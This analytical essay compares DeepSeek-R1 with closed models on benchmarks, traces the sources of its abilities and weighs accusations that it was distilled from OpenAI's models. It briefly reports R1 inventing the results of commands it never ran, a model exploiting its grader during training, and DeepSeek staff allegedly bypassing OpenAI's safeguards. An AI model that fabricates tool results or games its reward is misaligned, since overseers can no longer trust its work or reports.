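Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. In the May 2026 edition, R1 scores 139.9. OpenAI's o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, both released on 12 September 2024, score 136.0 and 136.7. The full o1, dated 17 December, scores 142.8.

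| ECI level | First closed model to reach it | First open-weight model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| 139 | o1, 17 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 1.1 months |
| 142 | o1, 17 December 2024 | updated R1, 28 May 2025 | 5.3 months |

The familiar four-month lag is measured from the release of o1-preview and o1-mini, both of which R1 beat. Measured from o1's release, the lag is about one month at the levels R1 reached, but R1 never reached o1's own score. A compromise is to assume that closed models improved steadily between September and December, in which case they would have passed R1's score around 1 November, for a lag of 2.6 months. Epoch AI's October 2025 edition has slightly different scores, with R1 at 138.0, and the same calculation gives 3.3 months.

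Scores on the index are also uncertain, with intervals of 137.4 to 145.2 for R1 and 139.8 to 148.7 for o1. Epoch AI accounts for this by resampling the benchmark results many times and recalculating the index each time. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If R1 passes that test against o1, its lag on the day of its release was zero, since o1 was still the highest-scoring model that customers could use. The published intervals overlap a good deal, but they don't show whether R1 passes, because the test compares the two models within each sample.

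OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. It scores 147.3, more than seven points above R1. An estimate of how far ahead the closed laboratories were in January 2025 should include o3, but a comparison of models the public could use at that time should not.

### Independent tests of R1

METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, tested R1 a few weeks after its release. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes 76 tasks in areas such as programming, cybersecurity and AI research, which required the model to plan, type commands into a computer and respond to the results. METR had paid human experts to do most of these tasks, which took them from 5 minutes to 8 hours, and it estimated times for 18 tasks that its experts lacked the skills to attempt. It then fitted a curve relating each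 model's success rate to the time a task took people, and used the curve to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

For R1 that length was 35 minutes, slightly better than o1-preview but much worse than the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. METR placed R1 roughly at the level of the frontier in September 2024. In its summary, METR gives a lag of seven months, apparently counting to its report in March 2025. Counting to R1's release, the lag is about four months, the same as R1's lag behind o1-preview on Epoch's index.

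V3 had scored 33 minutes, so DeepSeek's reinforcement learning had added only two minutes. This surprised METR, because R1 had beaten V3 by about 30 points on LiveCodeBench, though by only about 7 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests real bug fixes. R1 had learned to solve self-contained problems with checkable answers, and that skill seems to have transferred poorly to work with many steps. METR saw R1 invent the results of commands it had never run and repeatedly fail to correct its own mistakes.

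R1 did worse on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. Given 16 hours on each of six tasks, it performed like a human expert at the 28th percentile, about level with V3 and GPT-4o. It needed the full 16 hours to match what o1 achieved in one hour. GPT-4o had first appeared in May 2024, so the lag on this test was at least eight months, or twice as long as on the index.

These results may understate what R1 could do. The model had no built-in way to call tools, so METR had it write commands as blocks of code, and less than a week of adjusting this setup noticeably improved its results. METR thought that some basic further training for such work could help R1 significantly. Because the weights are open, anyone could attempt that training, so tests of the released model may miss part of what the release made possible.

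On 30 September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its own comparison. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI tested R1, the May update and the newer V3.1 against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models outperformed DeepSeek's on nearly all of them, with the widest margins in software engineering and cybersecurity.

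This is weak evidence of how close R1 was when it came out, since GPT-5 was more than six months newer. V3.1 is a fairer comparison, since DeepSeek released it two weeks after GPT-5. CAISI also compared models by country, not closed models with open ones, and its American models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The findings on cost changed too. In March, METR found that R1 was 5 to 28 times cheaper than closed models of similar ability. In September, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed cost among the areas where DeepSeek's models lagged.

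### From three months to four

A longer series of models is needed to tell whether R1's lag was unusual. In October 2025 Epoch AI averaged the lag between open and closed models since January 2023, across every level of the index where it could compare them. The average was 3.5 months, which it rounds to three, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it calculated, for each day since 1 January, how much earlier closed models had reached the level of that day's best open model. The average was four months.

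The increase from three months to four is too small to show that the gap widened, since four months lies well inside the earlier interval and the method had also changed. The result also depends on the rule for ties. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate rises from four months to six if an open model must have the higher score, instead of winning in 5% of samples.

The three-month average begins in January 2023, so it covers much of the period described by Epoch AI's November 2024 estimate that the best open models were about a year behind, including GPT-4's long lead. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that the lag fell by two thirds after R1. On the index, open models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, close to the 16 months that Epoch had counted for Llama 3.1 405B. The average is much lower because open models matched many other levels far sooner, and because Epoch treats a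 statistical tie as catching up. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as having caught up with GPT-4 with a score of 125 against 126.

### Public and private tests

Epoch AI warns that its average probably understates the gap. Companies with closed models do not always release their best ones, and open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks with secret questions, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on public benchmarks.

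Independent analysts who posted their results on an online forum in 2026 estimated the gap between open and closed models using 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open one. They found that open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, so the public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. On both sets, the gap had been smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

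Part of the difference may come from how people run the tests. Testers often use open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some of the private benchmarks are not fully private, and closed developers' access to them may have inflated closed models' scores and exaggerated the gap. The analysts also let Claude Opus 4.7 make the first judgement about which crossings to count, then overruled it in some cases. Still, the two sets share no benchmarks and show the same trend, which makes it more likely that the gap has really widened since R1.

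*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, argues that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable American companies do, and that closed models are more robust in use than open ones with similar scores. But it also expresses surprise that closed companies had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power they have. This counts against the expectation that chips alone would restore a long lead.

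In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. People who run models at home therefore wait longer for that performance than companies that can afford to run the full R1.

### Counting by generation

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis think that a continuous average hides how the gap behaves. They divide the history into periods of early scaling, reasoning models and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). In each period, a closed company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, and other developers then work out what it did. They scored models on a handful of benchmarks typical of each period, with the best result set at 100, and timed how long open models took to match the closed model that started the period.

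By this measure R1 started 12.1 points behind OpenAI's reasoning model, while Llama 2, the first open model to approach the frontier in the previous period, had started 35.8 points behind. DeepSeek's May 2025 update closed the remaining gap after 8.5 months. That figure appears to be counted from o1-preview in September 2024; counting from the full o1 would give about five months. In the agent period, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

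Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with every period. This seems too neat, since there are only three periods, they chose the benchmarks partly by taste, and the fall from 8.5 months to 4.8 or 6 is less than a halving. They also measure only how long an open model takes to match the closed models from the start of a period, by which time the closed companies have moved on. They admit that Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on their combined measure, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They think nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

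### The lag in cybersecurity

A general index may be a poor guide to the abilities that worry people most. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open-weight and frontier models on hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from what a technically minded beginner could do to what needs an expert. It also tested them on simulated company networks, including one with a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

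GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the networks. AISI trusts the network results less because it has fewer of them and because a model may stall from poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

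AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, a period that begins with R1. So it found the gap narrowing on cyber tasks, while the forum analysts found it widening across their benchmarks. The results are compatible because they cover different abilities, but they are a good reason not to talk about a single lag. AISI warns that the newer figure does not show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

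Other estimates from 2026 mostly fall at the upper end of AISI's range or just above it:

- In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.
- CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.
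- In September Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.
- In October it put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier.

NTIA had described the lag as the time the government has to respond to a dangerous ability. Judging by these estimates, that time was between four and eight months for hacking in 2026, rather than the three or four that the general index suggests.

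### Whether R1 narrowed the gap

The difference in score between the best open and closed models on the same date shows most clearly what R1 changed. The scores below come from the May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index. Each closed model is the best available on its date, so o3 appears only in April 2025.

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | Llama 3.1 405B, 129.1 | 1 |
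| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, 136.7 | Llama 3.1 405B, 129.1 | 8 |
| 26 December 2024 | o1, 142.8 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | 10 |
| 20 January 2025 | o1, 142.8 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.9 | 3 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3, 147.3 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.9 | 7 |
| 25 July 2025 | Grok 4, 147.4 | Qwen3, 145.8 | 2 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Qwen3, 145.8 | 4 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 8 |

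R1 cut the gap from ten points to three in a day, and within three months o3 had widened it to seven. Given the uncertainty in the scores, the gap was practically the same at its low points in July 2024, January 2025 and July 2025. Llama 3.1 had come level with the closed frontier before OpenAI opened a new gap with its reasoning models, and R1 closed most of that gap.

LeCun's remark that open models were "surpassing proprietary ones" was therefore wrong if he meant the best proprietary ones. In this index R1 came close to o1 but did not pass it, and no open model was ahead on any of the dates above. A weaker version of his claim holds up, since R1 outscored every closed model that Epoch had rated by then except o1, including the best that Anthropic and Google were selling. LeCun may also have meant that open models were gaining on closed ones, which was true in January 2025 but no longer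 by April.

R1 thus came at a low point in a gap that rises and falls, and its lag of one to four months on the general index was ordinary for the years around it. DeepSeek's speed in catching up with a new method was striking. GPT-4's lead on the index had lasted 14 months, while o1-preview's lasted little more than four. Anyone who expected closed models to lead by a year or more should have given up that expectation for general benchmark scores, and could already have doubted it after Llama 3.1.

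The expectation was more accurate for harder and less familiar work. R1 trailed by at least eight months on METR's research tasks, and by 2026 open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks. Aschenbrenner's forecast that closed models' lead would grow looks partly right from January 2025 onwards, though their lead on private benchmarks had not reached a full year by the middle of 2026, when his "next couple years" ended.

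## Where DeepSeek's ability came from, and what withholding could have blocked

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already keeping the weights of their best models private when DeepSeek built R1. R1 still trailed o1 by only a few months, so DeepSeek must have relied on something other than those weights. The possible sources are Western open weights such as Meta's Llama, published research, DeepSeek's own engineering, imported chips, and the outputs of closed models. If Meta and others had withheld their weights too, they would have blocked only the first of these.

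### What Llama contributed

DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, which it trained itself rather than starting from Llama. Outsiders cannot verify every detail, but the published weights show that V3 is a different kind of network, which DeepSeek could hardly have made by continuing to train Llama's weights. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama at the time, uses all of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses only about a twentieth of its own.

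*DeepSeek-R1* reports that two of the six smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning started from Llama models (Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B). Anyone who ran "R1" on an ordinary computer was running one of these six, so it was easy to mistake R1 itself for a Llama model.

Even for the small models, DeepSeek could have done without Meta's Llama. The distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, and the distilled Llama model, which is more than twice as large, scored 70.0%. The Llama model was three points ahead on graduate-level science questions and level on programming. Without Llama, DeepSeek would have published four small models instead of six, and the best of them would have been about as good.

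Meta's larger contribution probably came earlier. DeepSeek's first large language model, released in November 2023, closely followed the network design of Meta's Llama. This is the indirect route that NTIA had worried about, in which a foreign developer studies an American model instead of retraining it. Using Llama's design may have saved DeepSeek some time in 2023, though nobody seems to have measured how much. Meta had also published the design in a paper, so withholding the weights alone would not have hidden it.

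R1 is therefore evidence against the strong form of the second expectation, that China needs Western open weights to catch up. DeepSeek got near the frontier with its own base model, which would have been unlikely if it had needed those weights. But DeepSeek is only one company, and an unusually capable one. A developer with fewer chips and a weaker team has more to gain from a finished model it can retrain.

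### Published research

DeepSeek relied much more on other people's papers. The table lists some of the main ingredients of V3 and R1 and who first published them.

| Ingredient | Published by | Year |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer, the basic design of nearly all language models | Google | 2017 |
| Proximal Policy Optimization, the forerunner of R1's training algorithm | OpenAI | 2017 |
| Prompting a model to write out its reasoning | Google | 2022 |
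| vLLM, free software that DeepSeek used to generate answers during training | University of California, Berkeley | 2023 |
| Training a model to predict several tokens ahead | Meta | 2024 |
| Group Relative Policy Optimization, R1's training algorithm | DeepSeek | 2024 |
| Mixture of experts with many small experts | DeepSeek | 2024 |
| Latent attention, which saves memory | DeepSeek | 2024 |

The five Western entries are papers and a piece of software, which DeepSeek could use whether or not anybody published a model's weights. To deny DeepSeek this help, Western companies and universities would have had to keep ordinary research secret for years, starting with Google in 2017, long before anyone was arguing about open weights.

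DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1, and was already using it on mathematics problems. So when o1 appeared, DeepSeek had a method suited to training a reasoning model and a team that had worked with it. Within a few months, it also had a much stronger base model to apply the method to.

### DeepSeek's own engineering, and its chips

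The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* presents V3 as the work of a team trying to get as much as possible out of its hardware. It describes several of the team's own ideas, two of which illustrate the kind of work involved.

The first is latent attention. When a model writes text, it uses information from every earlier token, which it keeps in the chip's memory as a long list of numbers for each token. These lists take up a lot of memory when the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning. DeepSeek's design stores a short compressed list for each token instead and reconstructs most of what it needs from that.

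The second concerns the division of work inside the model. A mixture-of-experts model consists partly of many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores $s_i$. If some experts attract most of the tokens, the chips that hold them have too much to do while others wait. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead picks the experts with the highest values of

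$$s_i + b_i$$

where $b_i$ is an adjustment for expert $i$. After each training step, the system lowers $b_i$ by a fixed amount if that expert had too much work and raises it by the same amount if it had too little. The adjustment affects only which experts receive a token. It does not change how much their results count, so it interferes less with what the model is learning.

DeepSeek's researchers also trained V3 largely with numbers stored in 8 bits, which saves memory and time, and they claim to be the first to show that this works at such a scale. They arranged the work so that chips could keep calculating while exchanging data, which helps make up for the H800's slow connections.

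None of this would have worked without a lot of Nvidia hardware. Training V3 and R1 took about 2.9 million H800 GPU-hours in total. Withholding every American company's model weights would not have reduced DeepSeek's supply of these chips. Export controls are the policy that targets that supply, whatever one thinks of how well they have worked.

### The allegation that DeepSeek copied OpenAI

A developer can control access to a closed model's weights more easily than access to its answers, because it makes money by selling the answers. A competitor can open an account, ask many questions and train its own model on the replies.

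On 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation that it suspected came from DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. Soon afterwards, the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that DeepSeek "may have used" OpenAI's models in this way, which fairly described what outsiders knew.

In April, the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), calling it highly likely that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models. The committee relied heavily on OpenAI, which told it that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee had its own reasons to treat DeepSeek as a threat, and it did not publish account records or logs that would let outsiders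 check OpenAI's claims.

DeepSeek answered in September, when *Nature* published its paper. According to Scientific American, its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model's training data included AI-generated text from the web, like that of most language models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's examples, but thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that it did not need them.

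### How well the denial stands up

The company's own account contains some better evidence than the denial itself, if the account is true.

- DeepSeek stopped collecting text for V3's base model in July 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview. The answers by OpenAI models that the researchers found in their web data must therefore have come from GPT-4 and its relatives, which did not produce R1's kind of long, self-correcting reasoning.
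- R1-Zero learned without any worked examples and was almost as good as R1 at mathematics. If DeepSeek later added some of OpenAI's text to R1's training data, the reasoning ability was there already.
- The researchers ran a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could have trained on o1's outputs. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. On AIME 2025, whose questions did not exist when Alibaba trained the model, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

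The control experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without o1's help. It is weaker evidence of how far the method would have got with V3, because 22% is far below 80%. It also doesn't rule out that the data behind Qwen2-Math included ordinary answers from GPT-4.

OpenAI and DeepSeek flatly disagree about whether DeepSeek used closed models as graders. DeepSeek's researchers say its own models did the routine jobs. V3 judged which of two answers was more helpful, checked answers against reference solutions and tidied up R1-Zero's reasoning, and the older V2.5 wrote test cases for programming problems. They mention GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, only as a judge in two tests of finished models. This shows that DeepSeek had a way to use OpenAI's models, although it said that o1 was hard to reach from mainland China.

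DeepSeek's researchers denied copying OpenAI's reasoning, but their denial does not cover data unrelated to reasoning. They do not say in detail where they got the examples of writing, translation and factual answers that they reused from V3. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek has also said that it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under legal agreements. A supplier might have used a closed model to produce some of its text.

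Publishing the training data would settle much of the dispute over whether R1 was trained on OpenAI's outputs. In the expanded version of their paper, DeepSeek's researchers write that they are releasing the examples and problems used to train R1 "to the public at xxx", but they never filled in the address. They also write that they sent the data to the journal's reviewers as an attachment, so nobody else can search it for OpenAI's phrasing.

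The evidence makes it unlikely that copying explains R1's reasoning, but it leaves open whether V3 or R1 learned some of their general knowledge and style from OpenAI's models, by accident or on purpose. Successful replications of the method elsewhere don't help answer this question, because they show only what DeepSeek could have done. OpenAI and DeepSeek both have a stake in the answer, and each is holding back records that others would need to check its claims.

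### Later accusations, and how much distillation helps

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek was still training on American models' outputs, and that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had gone through intermediaries to hide where their requests came from. The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges, about 1%, to DeepSeek.

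Anthropic's figures are more specific than anything OpenAI had published about R1, but they are a competitor's summary of logs that outsiders cannot see. They provide little evidence about R1 itself, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model a month after R1. The 150,000 exchanges are about a fifth as many as the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. That would be enough to matter if each exchange produced one good example of a skill that DeepSeek's models lacked.

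Estimates of how much distillation narrows the gap are scarce. Amodei gave no data in Anthropic's statement of July 2026 for his claim that it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. The claim is about the difference between two lags,

$$G = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}$$

and outsiders can observe only the second. By Epoch AI's index it was about four months in early 2026. If Chinese developers would have been ten months behind without distillation, $G$ is six months, and if they would have been five months behind, $G$ is one. A short lag fits either case, so it cannot by itself show that distillation is responsible.

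DeepSeek's own experiments better show the size of the effect, at least when the teacher is much better than the pupil. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 26 points higher on AIME when trained on R1's reasoning samples than when trained with reinforcement learning alone. The advantage should shrink as the pupil's ability approaches the teacher's. It also depends on seeing the teacher's full reasoning, which OpenAI did not sell.

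### What hiding o1's reasoning protected

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought. If it had shown users everything, a buyer could have collected as much data as DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, which average 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens. At o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, that would have cost about $260,000, and perhaps several times as much if the buyer discarded wrong answers.

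Those samples would have been very useful to DeepSeek. After training on a similar set of samples from R1, the V3 base model scored 78.1% on AIME, less than two points below the finished R1. A company that had V3 and could buy o1's full reasoning could therefore have reached roughly the same performance while skipping most of the reinforcement learning.

Seeing OpenAI's hidden reasoning would not have saved DeepSeek much money, because DeepSeek's reinforcement learning cost under $300,000. Hiding the reasoning did make DeepSeek spend time finding a method that worked, and the DeepSeek-R1 paper lists approaches that failed. The researchers tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, an approach that OpenAI had done much to develop in published work. They found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was right, and the model learned to exploit the grader. They also tried the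 kind of search used by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in which the system explores many possible continuations and a second network estimates which are promising. Language offers far more possible continuations than Go, and they could not train the second network well enough.

These failures are also weak evidence that DeepSeek did not steal OpenAI's recipe, a possibility that Aschenbrenner's warning about spies had raised. A company with a stolen copy would have had little reason to try methods that failed. No public evidence suggests a theft.

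OpenAI could not hide that its approach worked. It had said publicly that it trained o1 to reason by reinforcement learning, and it had shown that scores rose with more of this training and with longer thinking. The Center for AI Safety made this point when it argued that adding reasoning to V3 had been fairly straightforward. Researchers who know that a method works will persist through failures that would otherwise have led them to give up.

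Other Chinese companies were also developing reasoning models. Alibaba released a preview of one, QwQ-32B, in November 2024, and it scored 50.0% on AIME in DeepSeek's tests. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article from Ng's DeepLearning.AI, describes R1 alongside Kimi k1.5, which Moonshot trained with its own version of reinforcement learning and announced at about the same time. Three Chinese companies would be unlikely to develop such models so close together if the method had been hard to guess.

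DeepSeek had put a preview called R1-Lite online in November, ten weeks after o1-preview. By the end of December it was using a model from the R1 series to improve the reasoning of V3's assistant version. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, had bet that a Chinese company would copy o1's approach within three months, and he won when DeepSeek released R1-Lite. His was one of the few predictions on the matter that gave a date.

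DeepSeek may not even have needed o1's example. Its researchers write that they ran the Qwen2-Math experiment "prior to the launch" of o1, though the sentence could mean only that Alibaba released Qwen2-Math before o1 came out. If they had begun the runs before o1's launch, they were already finding that plain reinforcement learning produces reasoning.

On the third expectation, secrecy did keep o1's reasoning out of competitors' training data, or most of it if OpenAI is right that DeepSeek extracted some. Even that protection was incomplete, since Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Secrecy about the method itself delayed competitors for between ten weeks and four months after OpenAI showed the result.

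### Why both sides can quote LeCun

In a post quoted by ITPro, LeCun praised DeepSeek's researchers for building new ideas "on top of other people's work". The evidence here supports him, although papers and software mattered more than Llama's weights.

Someone who favours withholding can take this as an admission that American companies were helping a competitor by publishing, and DeepSeek's first model is a reasonable example of that help.

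Advocates of openness can answer that most of DeepSeek's help came from sources that a rule about weights would not cover. To slow DeepSeek by a year, American companies and universities might have had to stop publishing research in about 2017, and OpenAI might have had to stop selling access to its models in much of the world. American developers would have lost something too, since they can now use the memory-saving attention method and training algorithm that DeepSeek has published.

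The openness side has the stronger case on R1, but LeCun's remark doesn't support the further claim that nothing could have made a difference. DeepSeek drew on several sources, of which chips would have been the hardest to replace. The sale of closed models' outputs may matter more for its successors than it did for R1.

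## What other developers did after the release

Other developers could build on R1 from 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released its weights and an outline of how it trained the model. They did not have the training data or the exact settings, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of attempts to reproduce the model. Much of the early work went into filling that gap.

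### Repeating the reinforcement learning

Hugging Face started a project called Open R1 about a week after the release. Its engineers planned to distil small models from R1 as DeepSeek had, repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and then take a base model through every stage of training to produce a reasoning model. They also added DeepSeek's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, to their free training library. DeepSeek had published the algorithm almost a year earlier, so R1's success seems to have created more demand for it than the original paper did.

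The cheapest reproduction cost less than $30. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, took a base model with 3 billion parameters and trained it on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to search for solutions and check its own work. This supports DeepSeek's account of how such behaviour emerges, but $30 is a poor guide to the cost of a useful model, since DeepSeek spent $202,000 on R1-Zero, starting from a far better base model.

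Among 7-billion-parameter models, training on R1's outputs still worked better than repeating R1-Zero's training. By April, the best open 7-billion-parameter reproduction of R1-Zero scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of the 30 questions, according to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025). DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size scored 55.5%, or 50.8% when Hugging Face tested it.

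Hugging Face announced on 26 May that it had completed the distillation step. The project's home page, *Open R1*, reports that the company's 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's equivalent. The project's list of milestones ends with that announcement, and neither of the other two steps is marked complete.

### Training on R1's answers

Distillation was popular because it was easier, though running R1 to collect its answers still took a lot of hardware. Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a progress report from two weeks after the release, describes fitting R1 on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, where it could answer only eight questions at a time. When the engineers doubled the number of chips, it could answer 32 at a time. R1's answers averaged about 6,000 tokens.

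Other groups published their own collections of R1's reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues compare the results in a table of 32-billion-parameter models, all versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. R1 itself scored 79.8%.

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |

Clark had been struck by how little data DeepSeek needed, but the Light-R1 team matched DeepSeek's result with about a tenth as much by keeping mainly problems that a weaker model usually got wrong. The comparison is slightly unfair to DeepSeek, because the Light-R1 and LIMO teams started from a Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained as an assistant. The LIMO team also took some of its 817 solutions from human experts and other models.

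Some of the published scores are probably too high. Only the Light-R1 and LIMO teams say they removed well-known test questions from their data, and the Light-R1 team found part of the MATH-500 test in several other datasets. On the newer AIME 2025, Light-R1's model scored 64.3%, about 9 points below its 2024 score, and LIMO's scored 44.5%, about 13 points below. The 2025 questions may also have been harder.

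A model trained on R1's outputs can outperform R1 on a narrow task. In March, Hugging Face trained Qwen models on 100,000 solutions R1 wrote to competitive programming problems. On very hard problems from international olympiads, the 7-billion-parameter version beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, and the 32-billion-parameter version beat R1.

These results encouraged people to expect reasoning models to run on ordinary devices. On 6 February, Meyer (2025) reported in *Reliable 'reasoning' AI agents may be just around the corner* that a Hugging Face researcher thought capable agents might soon run directly on computers and phones. DeepSeek went some way towards this in May, when it published an updated R1 and a new 8-billion-parameter version that runs on a single chip with 40 gigabytes of memory, according to *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models*.

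### How much sooner R1 made this possible

Before R1 came out, another Berkeley group had used distillation to try to imitate o1's reasoning, training Sky-T1, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 17,000 examples for under $450. The company Bespoke Labs later repeated the procedure with R1 as the teacher. Alex Dimakis, who worked on the new model, reported that it beat o1-preview in his tests.

R1 was a much better teacher than earlier open reasoning models such as Alibaba's QwQ, which had scored 30 points lower on AIME.

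Within two weeks of R1's release, Amazon, Together AI, Fireworks AI and others were offering it on their own servers, so customers could use a Chinese model without sending their data to China. Interconnects' *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI* describes American companies racing to host R1, and notes that most users accessed it through such services or applications like Perplexity.

If DeepSeek had not released R1, people might not have waited long for a comparable model. Alibaba published Qwen3 on 28 April 2025, and it scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's general index, against R1's 139.7. R1 brought open-weight reasoning of this quality forward by about three months if Alibaba would have released the same model on the same date anyway, and by more if Alibaba learned from R1 or hurried because of it. During that time, hundreds of thousands of examples of R1's reasoning became public.

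### Which reactions were already planned

People who said that R1 would speed up the race usually point to o3-mini, which OpenAI released on 31 January and which the Center for AI Safety described as the company's response to R1. But when OpenAI announced o3 in December, it said that the mini version would follow around the end of January, and Mowshowitz was already expecting it within weeks when he reviewed R1. DeepSeek may have influenced how OpenAI priced o3-mini, but OpenAI would have released it anyway. The model scored 141.5 on Epoch's index, a little below o1, so it did not advance the frontier.

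The most direct evidence of acceleration came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He did not say which ones, and added that the company was mostly excited to continue with its research plans. OpenAI did not release o3 as a standalone model until 16 April, nearly three months after R1.

In early February, OpenAI let customers use o3 indirectly through Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. The Center for AI Safety complained that OpenAI had launched it without a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, and that this appeared to break a voluntary commitment. People who worried about a race had this kind of haste in mind. It is unclear whether R1 caused it, since ordinary commercial pressure might have led OpenAI to do the same.

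The link to R1 is clearer for OpenAI's decision to show more of its models' reasoning. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January, Altman promised users a more detailed view and credited R1 with the change. OpenAI updated o3-mini about a week later, but users still saw a rewritten version of the chain of thought, not the raw text.

Altman also conceded in that session that OpenAI might be on the wrong side of history about sharing its work. The Interconnects piece argued that OpenAI should get no credit until its actions changed. That happened on 5 August, when OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. By the end of September, Epoch AI's data included four developers besides DeepSeek with an open-weight model at about R1's level or above.

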